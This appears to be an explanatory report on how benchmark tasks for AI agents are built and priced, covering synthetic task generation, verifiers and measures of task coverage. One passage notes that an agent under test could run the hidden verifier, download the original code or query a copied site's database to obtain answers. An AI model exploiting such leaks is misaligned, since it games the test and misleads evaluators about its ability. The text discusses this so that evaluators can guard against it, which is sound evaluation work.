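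Chu and colleagues argue that experts tend to make tasks hard by writing contrived puzzles, and that recordings give a more accurate picture of everyday work. They have good evidence that their tasks differ from hand-written ones, since 91% of the 1,280 distinct commands in their reference solutions do not appear in the hand-written Terminal-Bench.

They also report a correlation of only 0.20 between models' scores on the two benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because it covers just eight models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong. The models' scores on the 200 checked tasks also lie within 13.5 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for some of the difference in rankings.

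Experts can write tasks with ordinary difficulties instead of puzzles, as METR requested in its bounty. The recordings are not a fair sample of everyday work. Chu and colleagues note that most are planned demonstrations, with little of the trial and error of real debugging.

### What records cannot supply

Evaluators who take tasks from recorded work can only use what others have made available. Most companies keep their code private, and much office work leaves no record that evaluators could use to rebuild the starting state. Even on GitHub, requiring tests excludes 71% of the pull requests in *SWE-rebench V2*, so the remaining tasks come disproportionately from carefully tested projects. Long tasks are also scarce, because developers usually divide a large project into many small changes. Pull requests don't record how many hours the work took, so evaluators still have to measure or estimate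 how long each task takes a person.

Harvested tests are also limited because developers usually wrote them to confirm one particular fix and stop the bug from coming back, not to grade other people's solutions. A test may require a function name that the issue never mentions, and it gives no credit for a partial solution.

An evaluator who commissions a task can also commission a grader that suits it. METR asked for scores between 0 and 1 that reflect how much of the task the agent has done, and the gravitational-wave task in *EdgeBench* scores five parts of the analysis separately. An evaluator who takes tasks from recorded work and wants this kind of scoring has to build a new grader or have a model write one.

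### Can evaluators keep making longer tasks?

Evaluators therefore depend mostly on commissioning for long tasks, and they disagree about how long they can continue. METR staff expect the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially. They say that collecting human completion times for HCAST and RE-Bench, a suite of machine learning research tasks, took several researcher-years and that the set is still incomplete. They also expect long tasks to become less relevant, partly because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained.

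Rein told AXRP that time horizons might be doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours. If task length had to keep pace with that trend, timing two people on each of 50 tasks would take 25,600 hours a year later and about 205,000 the year after that.

It is less clear that writing the tasks becomes so much harder. The payment METR offered in its own bounty rose only in proportion to a task's length. *EdgeBench* credits about 25 people with collecting and curating its 134 tasks, which suggests that with enough staff, a company can assemble a large set of long tasks.

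One contributor to METR's suite disputes that writing is the bottleneck. They say they wrote a task of about 20 hours in less than 20 hours, and that most of their effort went into METR's required format and into finding and managing a tester. This is one person's recollection of one task, and they had years of practice making similar things as a hobby. But their account is consistent with METR's price of three times the human cost, which for a 20-hour task would pay for 20 hours each of writing, testing and everything else. It may also explain why Rein considers creating tasks so expensive, if he counts formatting and testing as part of creating them.

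The benchmark builders at Epoch AI accept that costs will rise but think budgets can rise too. Tom Adamczewski argues that knowing what AI systems can do becomes more valuable as they grow more powerful. His colleague Greg Burnham suggests thinking of benchmark costs as a share of AI companies' revenue. At $100 an hour, 25,600 hours of timing would cost about $2.6 million. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a nonprofit might struggle to. If developers paid, evaluators would depend on money from the companies whose models they test.

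Money also cannot speed up every part of the work. Many experts can write tasks at the same time, but Burnham personally reviews every problem for one of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks, which he says limits the benchmark's growth. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools double his speed, but warns that people are bad at estimating this. If time horizons double every four months, a one-off doubling of speed makes up for only four months of progress.

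Timing people has a stricter limit, because one person has to do the whole task. A 256-hour task takes more than six working weeks, during which time horizons would grow by about 30% on the same trend. A 2,048-hour task takes about a year, during which they would grow eightfold. So even with unlimited money, evaluators could keep timing people for perhaps another year or two before the results arrived too late to be useful.

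METR's concern about relevance is partly justified. *EdgeBench* shows that long runs can reveal abilities that short ones miss, but its tasks let an agent submit work repeatedly and get a reliable score each time, and few week-long jobs offer that. The longer the task, the more evaluators have to choose between work that is easy to grade and work that resembles a real job. When Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents reproduce existing programs, they chose work with precise specifications and did not time people doing it. Adamczewski calls the benchmark's human completion times guesses, and agents could do many of the early tasks before it was released.

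## How a model can generate tasks whose answers are known

Language models can write tasks far faster than experts, and they don't depend on what developers publish. But if a model could write only tasks it could solve, its tasks would soon be too easy for stronger models.

A model can generate a hard task with a known answer by starting from the answer. For example, a simple program can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. The program can therefore produce a problem it could not solve itself, along with the correct answer.

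A model can build a task that is too hard for it to solve from the instruction alone. This is possible when building the problem from its answer is much easier than finding the answer from the problem, and when the model keeps information that the agent never receives, such as the two primes whose product the agent must factor.

Starting from an answer guarantees only that at least one correct answer exists. The task will still be easy if the missing information is easy to recover. The verifier may reject other correct answers, or the agent may have no way to reach the one the builder had in mind. How much these problems matter depends on the kind of task.

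### Breaking code that works

A builder can make a programming task by damaging working code and asking the agent to repair it. The original code is the reference solution, and the project's existing tests are the verifier. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that does this for Python projects.

Pipelines that collect old bug fixes have to rebuild old versions of each project, and most of those attempts fail. Yang and colleagues set up the environment first and make the tasks afterwards. An agent installs the current version of a project once, and a person spends about eight minutes checking the installation and making sure a program can read the test results. Their toolkit then creates hundreds of bugs in that environment and keeps only those that cause at least one previously passing test to fail. A model writes each bug report from the damaged code, one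 of the failing tests and the error output.

The toolkit produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. The $1,360 includes bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. With a report for every task, the cost would be about five cents per task.

Yang and colleagues made the bugs in several ways and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1,000 bugs of each of four kinds.

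| How the toolkit makes the bug | Candidates that break a test | Median lines changed | Bugs fixed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56% | 3 | 802 |
| A program makes random edits, such as deleting a condition | 40% | 5 | 745 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 34% | 14 | 557 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35% | 24 | 507 |

The random edits support the argument most clearly. The program that makes them cannot fix code, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair a quarter of the resulting bugs. Some of those failures may be due to poor bug reports, and today's models are much stronger, but the program's lack of skill evidently did not make its tasks trivial.

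The bugs that a model inserted on request were the easiest to fix, and those that arose when a model tried to rewrite a function and got it wrong were the hardest. *BugPilot* (2025) found a similar pattern after having agents add features to existing projects and keeping the cases where they accidentally broke something. For all three models it tested, these bugs were harder to fix than bugs an agent had introduced deliberately, and both kinds were harder than those from SWE-smith. This is probably because a deliberate bug tends to be a small change in one place, while an accidental one can be spread throughout a whole piece of new code.

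Genuine mistakes may also be closer to the bugs that developers deal with. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) generates bugs from records of past fixes and compares them with SWE-smith's. Its bugs came out as more likely to occur in real development in 56% of cases for one version of the method and 61% for another, a modest advantage.

### Hiding a fact behind clues

A builder can also pick a fact and describe it so indirectly that an agent has to search for it. The best-known example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web. Human trainers wrote the questions, which have short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the trainers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not answer them.

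Suppose the answer is one film in a catalogue of a million, and the task builder gives clues that each fit 1% of films. Someone can check a proposed film by looking up each clue, but an agent that starts from one clue has 10,000 films to consider. The agent also has to reject films that fit most but not all of the clues, which *FALCA* (2026) describes as part of what makes BrowseComp difficult.

By the same arithmetic, a question can have a second correct answer. If the clues are independent, three of them will on average fit one other film in the catalogue by chance. A fourth reduces this to one chance in a hundred. The builder began with one film and never searched the other 999,999, so it hasn't ruled out a second match. It has to add more clues than seem necessary or do some of the search itself.

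Clues can also form a chain, in which the agent has to find one fact before it can look for the next. For example, a question might ask who designed the town hall in the place where a film's director was born. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 300 questions about Korea, has 160 chain questions and 140 that combine independent clues. The question writers were not allowed to use language models.

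A model can build a question with a known answer by extending a simpler one. It might start with a single figure in a company's annual report and write a question that an agent can answer with one tool call. It can then make the question deeper by replacing the company's name with a clue that requires another search, or wider by adding an unrelated question and asking for, say, the sum of the two answers. At each stage, the model only has to check the part it just added, because it already has the answer to the rest.

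That saves effort, but it can miss shortcuts. If the annual report contains an unusual phrase that also appears in the question, the agent can find the report with a single search and skip every earlier link, which turns a five-step task into a one-step task. Someone has to run an agent on the finished question to detect such shortcuts.

### Chaining easy steps

A model that can reliably do only short tasks can still create a long one by doing several in a row and combining them into a single task. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on a simulated desktop computer, where an agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard.

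The pipeline begins with a short description of an imaginary user. A model looks at the desktop and proposes a simple subtask that this user might do, which should take at most five actions. An agent then tries it, with a limit of ten actions, and another model checks the screenshots. If the agent completed only part of the subtask, a further model rewrites the subtask's description to match what the agent did. The pipeline then proposes a follow-up subtask that builds on the current state of the desktop, and repeats the process. At the end, a model merges the subtasks into one instruction. The first subtask alone is a level 1 task, the first two make a level 2 task, and so on up to level 6.

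In one example, the imaginary user is a final-year student at Kentucky Wesleyan College. The agent searches for the college's 2024 academic calendar, finds the graduation date, opens the calendar application, scrolls back from March 2025 to June 2024, creates an event called "Graduation Day" and sets a reminder for the day before. Each step is easy for an agent that has just completed the previous one, but an agent under test has to plan and carry out the whole sequence from a single instruction.

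Xie and colleagues generated over 6,000 tasks for about $0.60 per full sequence of six subtasks. They estimate that people would charge between $4 and $425 for tasks in comparable benchmarks, but this assumes wages of $2 to $25 an hour. Their own cost is also low because the environment already existed.

From level 1 to level 6, the average task length rises from 5 actions to 45, and the average number of applications from 1.2 to 3.3. With no harness beyond a basic prompt, the success rate of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, falls from 18% to 4%. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 failed every task above level 3, although it had proposed the subtasks and planned their execution. This fits the argument that a model can build tasks it cannot solve.

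The newest model Xie and colleagues tested is GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They ran it in Agent S3, a harness that adds planning and self-checking, and it passed 62% of tasks at level 1 and 14% at level 6. Current agents would probably do better.

### Does keeping information from the agent make the difference?

To test whether chaining helps, Xie and colleagues compared it with having the same model write a long task in one go. They had the same agent attempt each of these tasks and kept only the ones it completed. They then ran GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 on the tasks from both methods.

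| Method | Length in actions | Builder obtained a working solution | GPT-5.1 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one go, easy | 5–10 (target) | 64% | 60% |
| Written in one go, medium | 10–20 (target) | 33% | 51% |
| Written in one go, hard | 20–30 (target) | 11% | 48% |
| Chained, level 1 | 5 (average) | 65% | 62% |
| Chained, level 3 | 23 (average) | 57% | 20% |
| Chained, level 6 | 45 (average) | 52% | 14% |

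When the builder has to solve the whole task at once, it loses nearly nine-tenths of its hard tasks, and agents find the remaining ones manageable. Chaining avoids this because the builder only has to solve the next step. GPT-5.1 passed 48% of the hard tasks written in one go and 20% of the chained tasks at level 3, which is the fairest comparison because the two sets have tasks of similar length.

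Part of that gap may come from tasks that are faulty rather than difficult. In the Kentucky example, the level 2 instruction asks for the date and time of the ceremony, but the subtask asked only for the date. The merging model evidently added the time, so an agent could fail for omitting something the builder never found. The example also has the agent set a reminder for a May 2024 event on a calendar that apparently opened in March 2025. An agent can do this, but no student would want a reminder for an event that has already passed.

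Xie and colleagues had people check 100 samples spread across the levels. The reviewers judged 91% of the tasks feasible and realistic, found that the subtasks followed logically in 90%, and agreed with the verifier in 88%. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues made small changes that turned successful results into failures, such as saving a file under an almost correct name, and the verifier wrongly accepted 12% of them. Such errors matter most when pass rates are low. Each model attempted 50 tasks per level, so o4-mini's 4% pass rate at level 6 is only two tasks, and both could be verifier errors.

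People completed 14 of 20 tasks (70%) sampled from level 6, so most tasks at that level are possible, and the gap between people and GPT-5.1 is too large for faulty tasks to explain. But a substantial minority of the tasks could still be broken or confusing.

### Longer tasks are not always deeper

The chained tasks seem to be hard mainly because they are long. If GPT-5.1 had an independent 62% chance of completing each subtask, it would complete two in a row 38% of the time, three 24% of the time and six 6% of the time. Its actual pass rates were 32%, 20% and 14%. The first two are close to the calculated rates and the third is higher, so combining the subtasks does not seem to have added much difficulty beyond the chance of failing each one.

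Difficulty that comes from chaining subtasks can disappear quickly. An agent that completes each subtask 95% of the time would pass 74% of six-step chains, and one that reaches 99% would pass 94%. The builder can add more steps, but then the test measures reliability at easy work. Such reliability is worth measuring, especially for agents that people leave unattended, but it gives little evidence of whether an agent can do anything new.

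*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of length in command-line tasks, work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task needs, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one before it can choose the commands for the next. Renaming a thousand files takes a lot of work but has a depth of one, since an agent can write a single script and never look at the result.

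Huang and colleagues estimated each task's depth by telling agents they had a limited number of turns, from 1 to 80, and recording the smallest limit at which at least one of two models passed. They sampled 734 tasks from six datasets. Of the 296 synthetic tasks that their main model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer. In two of the four synthetic datasets, nearly nine in ten solved tasks needed only one turn.

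Tasks with human involvement were not much deeper than the synthetic ones. Three turns were enough for 89% of the solved tasks from the hand-written Terminal-Bench and 90% of those from *TerminalWorld*. The synthetic tasks had much longer reference solutions, with a median of 68 lines compared with 17, so generation had added work but not depth.

The audit may understate depth because it measures only tasks that the main model solved, which were 53 of 210 in one synthetic dataset and 58 of 200 in another. The unsolved tasks may include the deepest ones, as well as some that are broken.

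Huang and colleagues also built a pipeline to produce deeper tasks. As in *AgentSynth*, an agent carries out each part of a task before writing it down, then starts the next part from the resulting state. But each part must include a step where the usual approach fails in that software, for example because an old version has an unexpected default setting. The instruction states the goal but doesn't mention the problem, and the next part must use something that exists only if the agent has solved that problem.

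The builder runs into these problems while working and records how it got past them, so it doesn't need to invent or foresee them. This method produced 105 tasks at about $1.08 each, not counting the cost of measuring their depth. The main model solved 54, and 44 of those needed a limit of at least 40 turns. Delivering the parts one at a time did not account for the depth. When Huang and colleagues merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions, the measured depth stayed the same or rose in 68% of them.

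The best of six current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47% of these tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. Length still explains much of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed about 88% of the parts it reached, and an agent with that success rate on each part would complete six in a row 46% of the time.

### Why judgement is harder to generate

Broken code, hidden facts and chained steps all test an agent's ability to search or to carry out a long procedure. In each case the builder starts with a known answer, such as the original code or a record of the steps, and hides it from the agent. Many important tasks, such as deciding whether a company should enter a new market or designing a good experiment, give the builder no correct answer to start from. It could write a rubric, but its own judgement would limit the grading, because it would have to recognise an answer better than any it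 could produce.

When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers had to judge for themselves whether the designs were useful. A generated verifier could have checked that the proposed evaluations ran without errors, but useless evaluations can also run without errors.

Builders can turn some tasks that require judgement into searches for a known flaw by planting one. For example, a model could take a sound analysis, replace the comparison group with an unsuitable one, and ask an agent to review the result. As with breaking working code, the model knows the answer because it introduced the mistake, and the task tests a skill that reviewers need. But this method only covers mistakes that the builder thought of, and an agent that knows there is one planted flaw has an easier job than a reviewer who doesn't know whether there are any. If experience with code is a guide, flaws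 planted on request will also be easier to spot than genuine ones.

This limit is not absolute, because a builder can sometimes use real outcomes, such as whether a prediction came true, as answers that neither it nor the agent had at the time. But these answers are not available until the events have happened.

### Generating the environment as well

*AgentSynth* needs a ready-made environment, but in several other pipelines models write the environment too. One example is SynthAPI, which Szot, Abnar and colleagues built at Apple and describe in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026).

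A builder model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with no internet access, first invents an app. It chooses a name, writes a short description and lists things a user can do, such as starting a return or applying a discount code. The app belongs to one of eight categories, including shopping, finance and fitness. The builder then defines the kinds of records the app needs, such as products, customers, addresses and orders for a shop. Finally, it writes Python functions that read or change those records. These functions become the agent's tools, and the median app has 144 of them.

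To create a task, the pipeline picks a few of the app's listed functions, usually one to three, and asks the builder for an instruction that uses them, such as "buy the cheapest red mug". The builder writes a verifier that compares the database before and after an attempt. It then fills the database with whatever the task requires, in this case some mugs and a customer account, and adds batches of irrelevant records to make the right ones harder to find.

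The builder next writes a reference solution that uses the same tools as the agent. The information gap makes this easier for the builder, which can see the whole database and order the right mug directly by its product number. The agent starts with a few general tools that list the available apps and functions. It has to find the right function, search for mugs, compare prices and look up the customer's address before it can place the same order.

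The pipeline keeps a task only if it meets two conditions:

v(DB₀) = 0 and v(run(π, DB₀)) = 1

Here v is the verifier, DB₀ is the starting database and π is the reference solution. The verifier must reject the starting database, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, and accept the database that the reference solution produces.

This removes verifiers that always pass or always fail, but not all bad ones. A verifier that accepts any order for a red mug would meet both conditions and also pass an agent that bought the most expensive one. The builder might also misread its own instruction in the same way when writing the verifier and the solution, so the verifier would accept a wrong result. Catching such errors takes further checks with deliberately wrong attempts, independent solvers or people.

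### The order in which a builder writes the parts

Szot and colleagues start with the instruction and fit the verifier to it. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents reason about what other agents know, starts with a formal statement of the goal. Its builder then writes a story and a set of private facts for each agent. Because the story is based on the formal goal, the two are more likely to match.

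Designing tasks around what a program can check may favour tasks that are easy to check. *OpenComputer* (2026), which generates tasks in desktop software, tries to avoid this by having a model generate realistic user goals without giving it the available verification tools. If the existing tools can't check a goal, the pipeline tries to extend them. This should give more natural tasks, but the new checking code can contain errors. *AutoGym* (2026) instead starts by assigning each task a pattern of reasoning at one of three levels of complexity.

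### Environments taken from the web

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, uses agents to collect real data from the web rather than having a model invent the contents of a database. It takes its themes from the descriptions of existing online tools and from product plans in various industries. For each theme, an agent organises the data it collects into a database, then writes tools to search and change it. After filtering, the project had 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The filter was lenient, since a tool only had to run and pass more than half of its own tests.

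*Agent-World* creates tasks by two methods. In the first, a model draws a graph of an environment's tools and marks how strongly each depends on the others. If one tool creates an order and another looks up an order by its number, the second depends strongly on the first. A program then takes a random walk through the graph, favoring strong links, to get a sequence of tools. It fills in real values from the database and runs the sequence. After the run, a model writes a question whose answer is the result, without naming the tools.

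The second method produces tasks that a simple sequence can't express, such as going through every record and treating some differently. A model first writes a difficult question, then a Python program to answer it. The program's output becomes the stored answer, and the model writes another program to check attempts against it. Here the model does have to solve its own problem, so errors in its reasoning can end up in the answer key. Its main advantage over a model attempting the task is that it sees descriptions of the database and tools, which the question conceals.

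*Agent-World* has an agent attempt each task five times and keeps the tasks with at least two consistent successes. Yet when a stronger commercial model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, made ten attempts at each task, it solved most of them only once. The pipeline also rewrites tasks to make them harder, which could explain the low success rate, but so could ambiguous questions or overly strict grading. A person would have to inspect the failures to find the cause.

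Models can also build copies of websites, which are useful because agents can do damage on real sites and evaluators can't reset them. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 uses screenshots of a site to write a working copy, including its database. It then tests the copy in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. The process took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, which includes the cost of generating about 50 tasks. A commercial replica can cost thousands of times as much.

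Chae and colleagues copied 149 websites and made 7,400 tasks for them. One task, on a copy of an apartment-rental site, is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its price. The builder gets the answer with a single database query, while an agent has to find the city, sort the results and read the page.

Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks and judged that 90% could be carried out as described, but that the verifier gave the correct result for only 76%. With a sample this small, the verifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer was no longer correct. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the builder's query reliably exposes this fault, which is easy to fix once noticed. In the copied sites, navigation always worked,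 but search worked in only 81% of cases.

### What a test needs that training does not

Most of these collections are meant for training models, including those by Yang and colleagues, Szot and colleagues, and Chae and colleagues. *Agent-World* is also meant for training, but it draws fresh tasks in a sample of its environments to find an agent's weaknesses as well. *AgentSynth* is meant for both training and testing, while *OpenComputer* and *EnactToM* are benchmarks.

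The training collections are often very large. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps, counting the same instruction with a different starting database as a separate task. *AgentOmnia* (2026) has 52,361 tasks, mostly from graphs of tool dependencies. *SCALECUA* (2026) can produce about 35,000 candidate tasks a day for agents that operate a computer. It reports that 94.5% of its generated verifiers are executable, but a verifier that runs can still give wrong verdicts.

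Training can tolerate many faulty tasks. A common method is to run an agent on each task, keep the attempts that pass and train a model on those. If a task's verifier rejects every attempt, the developer wastes some computing time and the task adds nothing to the training data. In a test, the same task counts as a failure for every agent. If a quarter of a suite's verifiers rejected every attempt, a perfect agent would score 75%. Verifiers that accept wrong results do harm in both training and testing, but in a test they can also make a weak agent look as good as a strong one.

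The filters would have to change too. Szot and colleagues kept only tasks that another model, GLM-5.2, solved within four attempts, because they needed successful attempts to train on. *Agent-World* requires two successes in five attempts. These rules discard valid tasks that current agents can't solve, which are the ones an evaluator most wants. They also undo the main benefit of building from the answer, since a solver's ability again limits how hard the tasks can be.

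An evaluator who keeps unsolved tasks needs other evidence that they are possible, and a reference solution written with privileged information is not quite enough. If the solution uses a product number that none of the agent's tools can reveal, the task passes SynthAPI's filter but no agent can complete it. The evaluator could require the reference solution to obtain every value through the agent's own tools, or ask a skilled person to try the task. Huang and colleagues' builder comes closer to this standard because it explores the same offline environment as the agent and finds its own way past each obstacle.

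The evaluator also has to keep the builder's information from the agent. In SWE-smith, the failing tests come from the project itself, so an agent may be able to run the verifier while it works. The bug report includes code that reproduces the failure. The undamaged program is also public, so an agent with internet access could download it and copy the missing lines. To test agents on these tasks, an evaluator would need to hide some of the project's tests, shorten the report and block access to the original program. A recreated website needs similar protection, because an agent that could query its database directly would get the answer in one step, as the builder did.

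## Which skills the tasks cover, and how to widen the range

A large suite can still do a poor job of covering the skills that matter. For example, a thousand refund requests with different customers and wording test a very narrow range of skills if an agent can complete them all with the same three tool calls.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) had a model sort tasks from 43 agent benchmarks into the 23 job families of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The tasks they sampled from WebShop's 12,251 online-shopping tasks fell into only two families, while the 214 tasks in AssistantBench, in which agents research practical questions on the web, fell into ten.

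### Measuring variety in tool use

Job families are a coarse measure, since every task at an airline desk might fall into the same one. For agents that work with a fixed set of tools, Keren and colleagues define coverage by each task's tool sequence, the ordered list of tools in its reference solution. The sequence describes the task's procedure and leaves out names, dates and wording.

Take two invented suites of four airline tasks each. In the narrow suite, every task has the same solution: look up the customer, look up the booking, cancel it. The mixed suite has these four:

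- look up the customer, look up the booking, cancel it
- look up the customer, look up the booking, add bags
- look up the customer, search flights, book one
- look up the booking, search flights, change the flight

The simplest measure is the number of distinct sequences. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct runs of consecutive tools within the sequences, divided by the total number of runs. The mixed suite has eight pairs of consecutive tools, and only one pair (customer, then booking) occurs twice, so its ratio for pairs is 7/8.

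Edit distance is the lowest total weight of the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Keren and colleagues give inserting or deleting a tool a weight of 1. Replacing a tool has a weight of 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, such as another kind of look-up, 0.66 if the two are alike only in that both read the database or both write to it, and 1 otherwise. Turning the first mixed task into the second means replacing "cancel" with "add bags", which has a weight of 0.66.

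Entropy measures how evenly a suite uses the tools. If p is a tool's share of all calls, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the tools.

| Measure | Narrow suite | Mixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 1 | 4 |
| Type-token ratio, pairs | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Average edit distance between tasks | 0 | 1.21 |
| Entropy of tool use, in bits | 1.58 | 2.63 |

Each measure has a weakness. Entropy ignores the order of the calls. The type-token ratio falls as a suite grows, so adding an exact copy of the mixed suite would halve its ratio without removing any skill. Edit distance tends to rise with length, because long sequences can differ in more places.

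Tool sequences are also of little use when an agent does everything through a command line, since it calls the same tool every time. An evaluator can count distinct commands instead, as Chu and colleagues did for their terminal recordings. When the agent should refuse a request, the solution may not change the database, even if the reason for refusing is subtle. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, handles this by labelling tasks with 36 capability tags. Some tasks require the agent to refuse because of a policy, and others require it to make a change without damaging a protected record.

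### Building tasks outward from coverage

Task writers who start from a story tend to reuse the same tool sequences. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench have only 30 distinct ones. Keren and colleagues therefore built TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), a method that picks varied tool sequences before anyone writes a story, then builds a task from each one.

With 14 tools, there are about 105 million possible sequences of seven calls, but most make no sense. Many, for example, change a booking after cancelling it. TASTE learns which sequences are plausible with an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that here predicts each tool from the previous two.

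The method repeatedly samples a sequence and asks a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, whether it could arise in a realistic customer request. The judge also points out the faulty steps in a sequence it rejects. TASTE keeps two tables of counts, one for three-tool runs in plausible sequences and one for runs that end in a faulty step. It then chooses the next tool t after the two previous tools c with probability

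P(t | c) ∝ ( S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ )^T

where S⁺(t | c) = ( C⁺(c, t) + 0.1 ) / ( C⁺(c) + 0.1 × N )

C⁺(c, t) is how often t followed c in the plausible table, C⁺(c) is how often any tool followed c, and N is the number of tools. S⁻ is calculated the same way from the faulty table. The added 0.1 keeps unseen combinations possible. Keren and colleagues set λ, the weight of the negative evidence, to 1. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1, so early samples stay close to the best-supported patterns and later ones vary more.

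Suppose the two previous calls looked up a booking and cancelled it, and each table has ten entries for that context. The next call sent a compensation certificate in six plausible cases and one faulty case, and changed the flight in no plausible cases and eight faulty cases. With T at 1, the certificate gets a weight of 6.1/1.1, or 5.5, and the flight change gets 0.1/8.1, or 0.012. The model is therefore about 450 times as likely to choose the certificate as the flight change.

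After 3,000 attempts, 86.7% of the model's airline sequences were acceptable, compared with 6.7% of sequences drawn at random. A version built from counts of the existing tasks, with no further training, reached 16.7%. Learning from rejected sequences added 10 percentage points after 400 attempts and 20 after 800. These figures are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests small samples. Acceptance by a judging model is also only a proxy for whether a sequence makes sense.

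An alternative to the n-gram model is to ask a strong model for varied sequences. Keren and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences and compared them with 100 of the same lengths from the n-gram model. Luna produced 56 distinct sequences with a type-token ratio of 0.49, while the n-gram model produced 68 with a ratio of 0.84. The average edit distances were close, at 3.34 and 3.51, and Luna used the tools slightly more evenly. The n-gram model therefore helps mainly by finding new combinations, though nobody checked whether either set was plausible.

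TASTE next draws a pool of 2,000 different sequences and chooses as many as the benchmark needs, for instance 50. It uses K-medoids clustering, which divides the pool into K groups and picks the member of each group with the smallest total edit distance to the rest. Grouping spreads the choices across the pool, and picking central members avoids outliers. If the judge rejects a member, TASTE takes the next closest.

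### From a sequence to a difficult customer

For each chosen sequence, a model invents a customer with a reason to need those steps in that order, then writes the database records. The instructions at this stage are deliberately explicit. In one airline task, Liam Cohen gives his customer number and two booking numbers, then asks to move a delayed flight to 5 June, add two bags to his other booking and receive a $50 certificate for the delay.

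Programs check that the records exist and that the reference solution runs. Then a verifier agent tries the task with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with about 30% of the arguments hidden. It has to get the missing details from the customer. If the hints were complete, it could copy the answer without talking to the customer, but without any hints it might fail a valid task because the task was hard.

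Keren and colleagues tested this check on 136 original tasks whose faults were known from a corrected version of the benchmark. Their published rates imply that it passed only two of the 17 faulty tasks but also rejected about a fifth of the sound ones. They conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. That holds when about one task in eight is faulty, as in this sample, but if a larger share were faulty, a larger share of the accepted tasks would be too. They also reviewed the 15 finished tasks that no agent solved by hand and judged them all valid.

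The last stage makes the task harder without changing its reference solution. A stronger model, Gemini-3-Pro, chooses from a list of ways to mislead an agent, adds decoy records and rewrites the customer's instructions. In the harder version, Liam Cohen no longer gives his booking numbers, and he has a second, similar booking to Newark that the agent must leave alone. He also insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150 instead of $50. If the harder task no longer passes the checks, TASTE uses a milder rewrite, and if that also fails, it keeps the explicit version.

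Writing a story to fit a sequence of calls can produce odd results. One retail customer makes about 14 requests in a single conversation and asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The sequence included the repeated call, so the story needed a reason for it.

### How the new tasks compare with the old

The result is τᶜ-Bench, which has 278 tasks in the three settings of τ²-bench and cost $725 to generate. Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of an agent with a model that plays the customer. The pass rates below are for Gemini-3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the customer.

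| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
| Average calls per reference solution | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |
| Type-token ratio (runs of 2 to 6) | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average edit distance | 3.8 → 8.4 | 4.9 → 7.1 | 4.3 → 5.5 |
| Entropy of tool use, in bits | 2.60 → 3.50 | 3.23 → 3.38 | 3.86 → 4.34 |
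| Pass rate | 82% → 56% | 87% → 55% | 94% → 61% |

In their summary, Keren and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The 0.28 is its pass^3 score (three passes in a row) on the new airline tasks, compared with 0.68 on the old ones. Its lowest ordinary pass rate is 34%, down from 72%, when it also plays the customer.

The new tasks can distinguish agents that the old ones could not. With the same customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 72% on the original airline tasks, but it still scored 64% on the new ones. However, Gemini models wrote the new tasks, which may have affected Gemini-3-Flash's score.

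The type-token ratio rose by up to 111%, and edit distance by up to 124%. Much of the increase in edit distance comes from longer solutions. The airline edit distance per call fell from about 1.3 to 0.7.

The verifier also checks less than these measures suggest, because it compares only the final database. Seven of the ten calls in Liam Cohen's task change nothing, so an agent could ignore his request for a list of airports and still pass. The telecom figures are the most convincing. The reference solutions there contain only calls that change something, and the number of distinct pairs of consecutive tools rose from 57 to 279 while the solutions grew by only two calls on average.

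### Broader tasks or harder customers?

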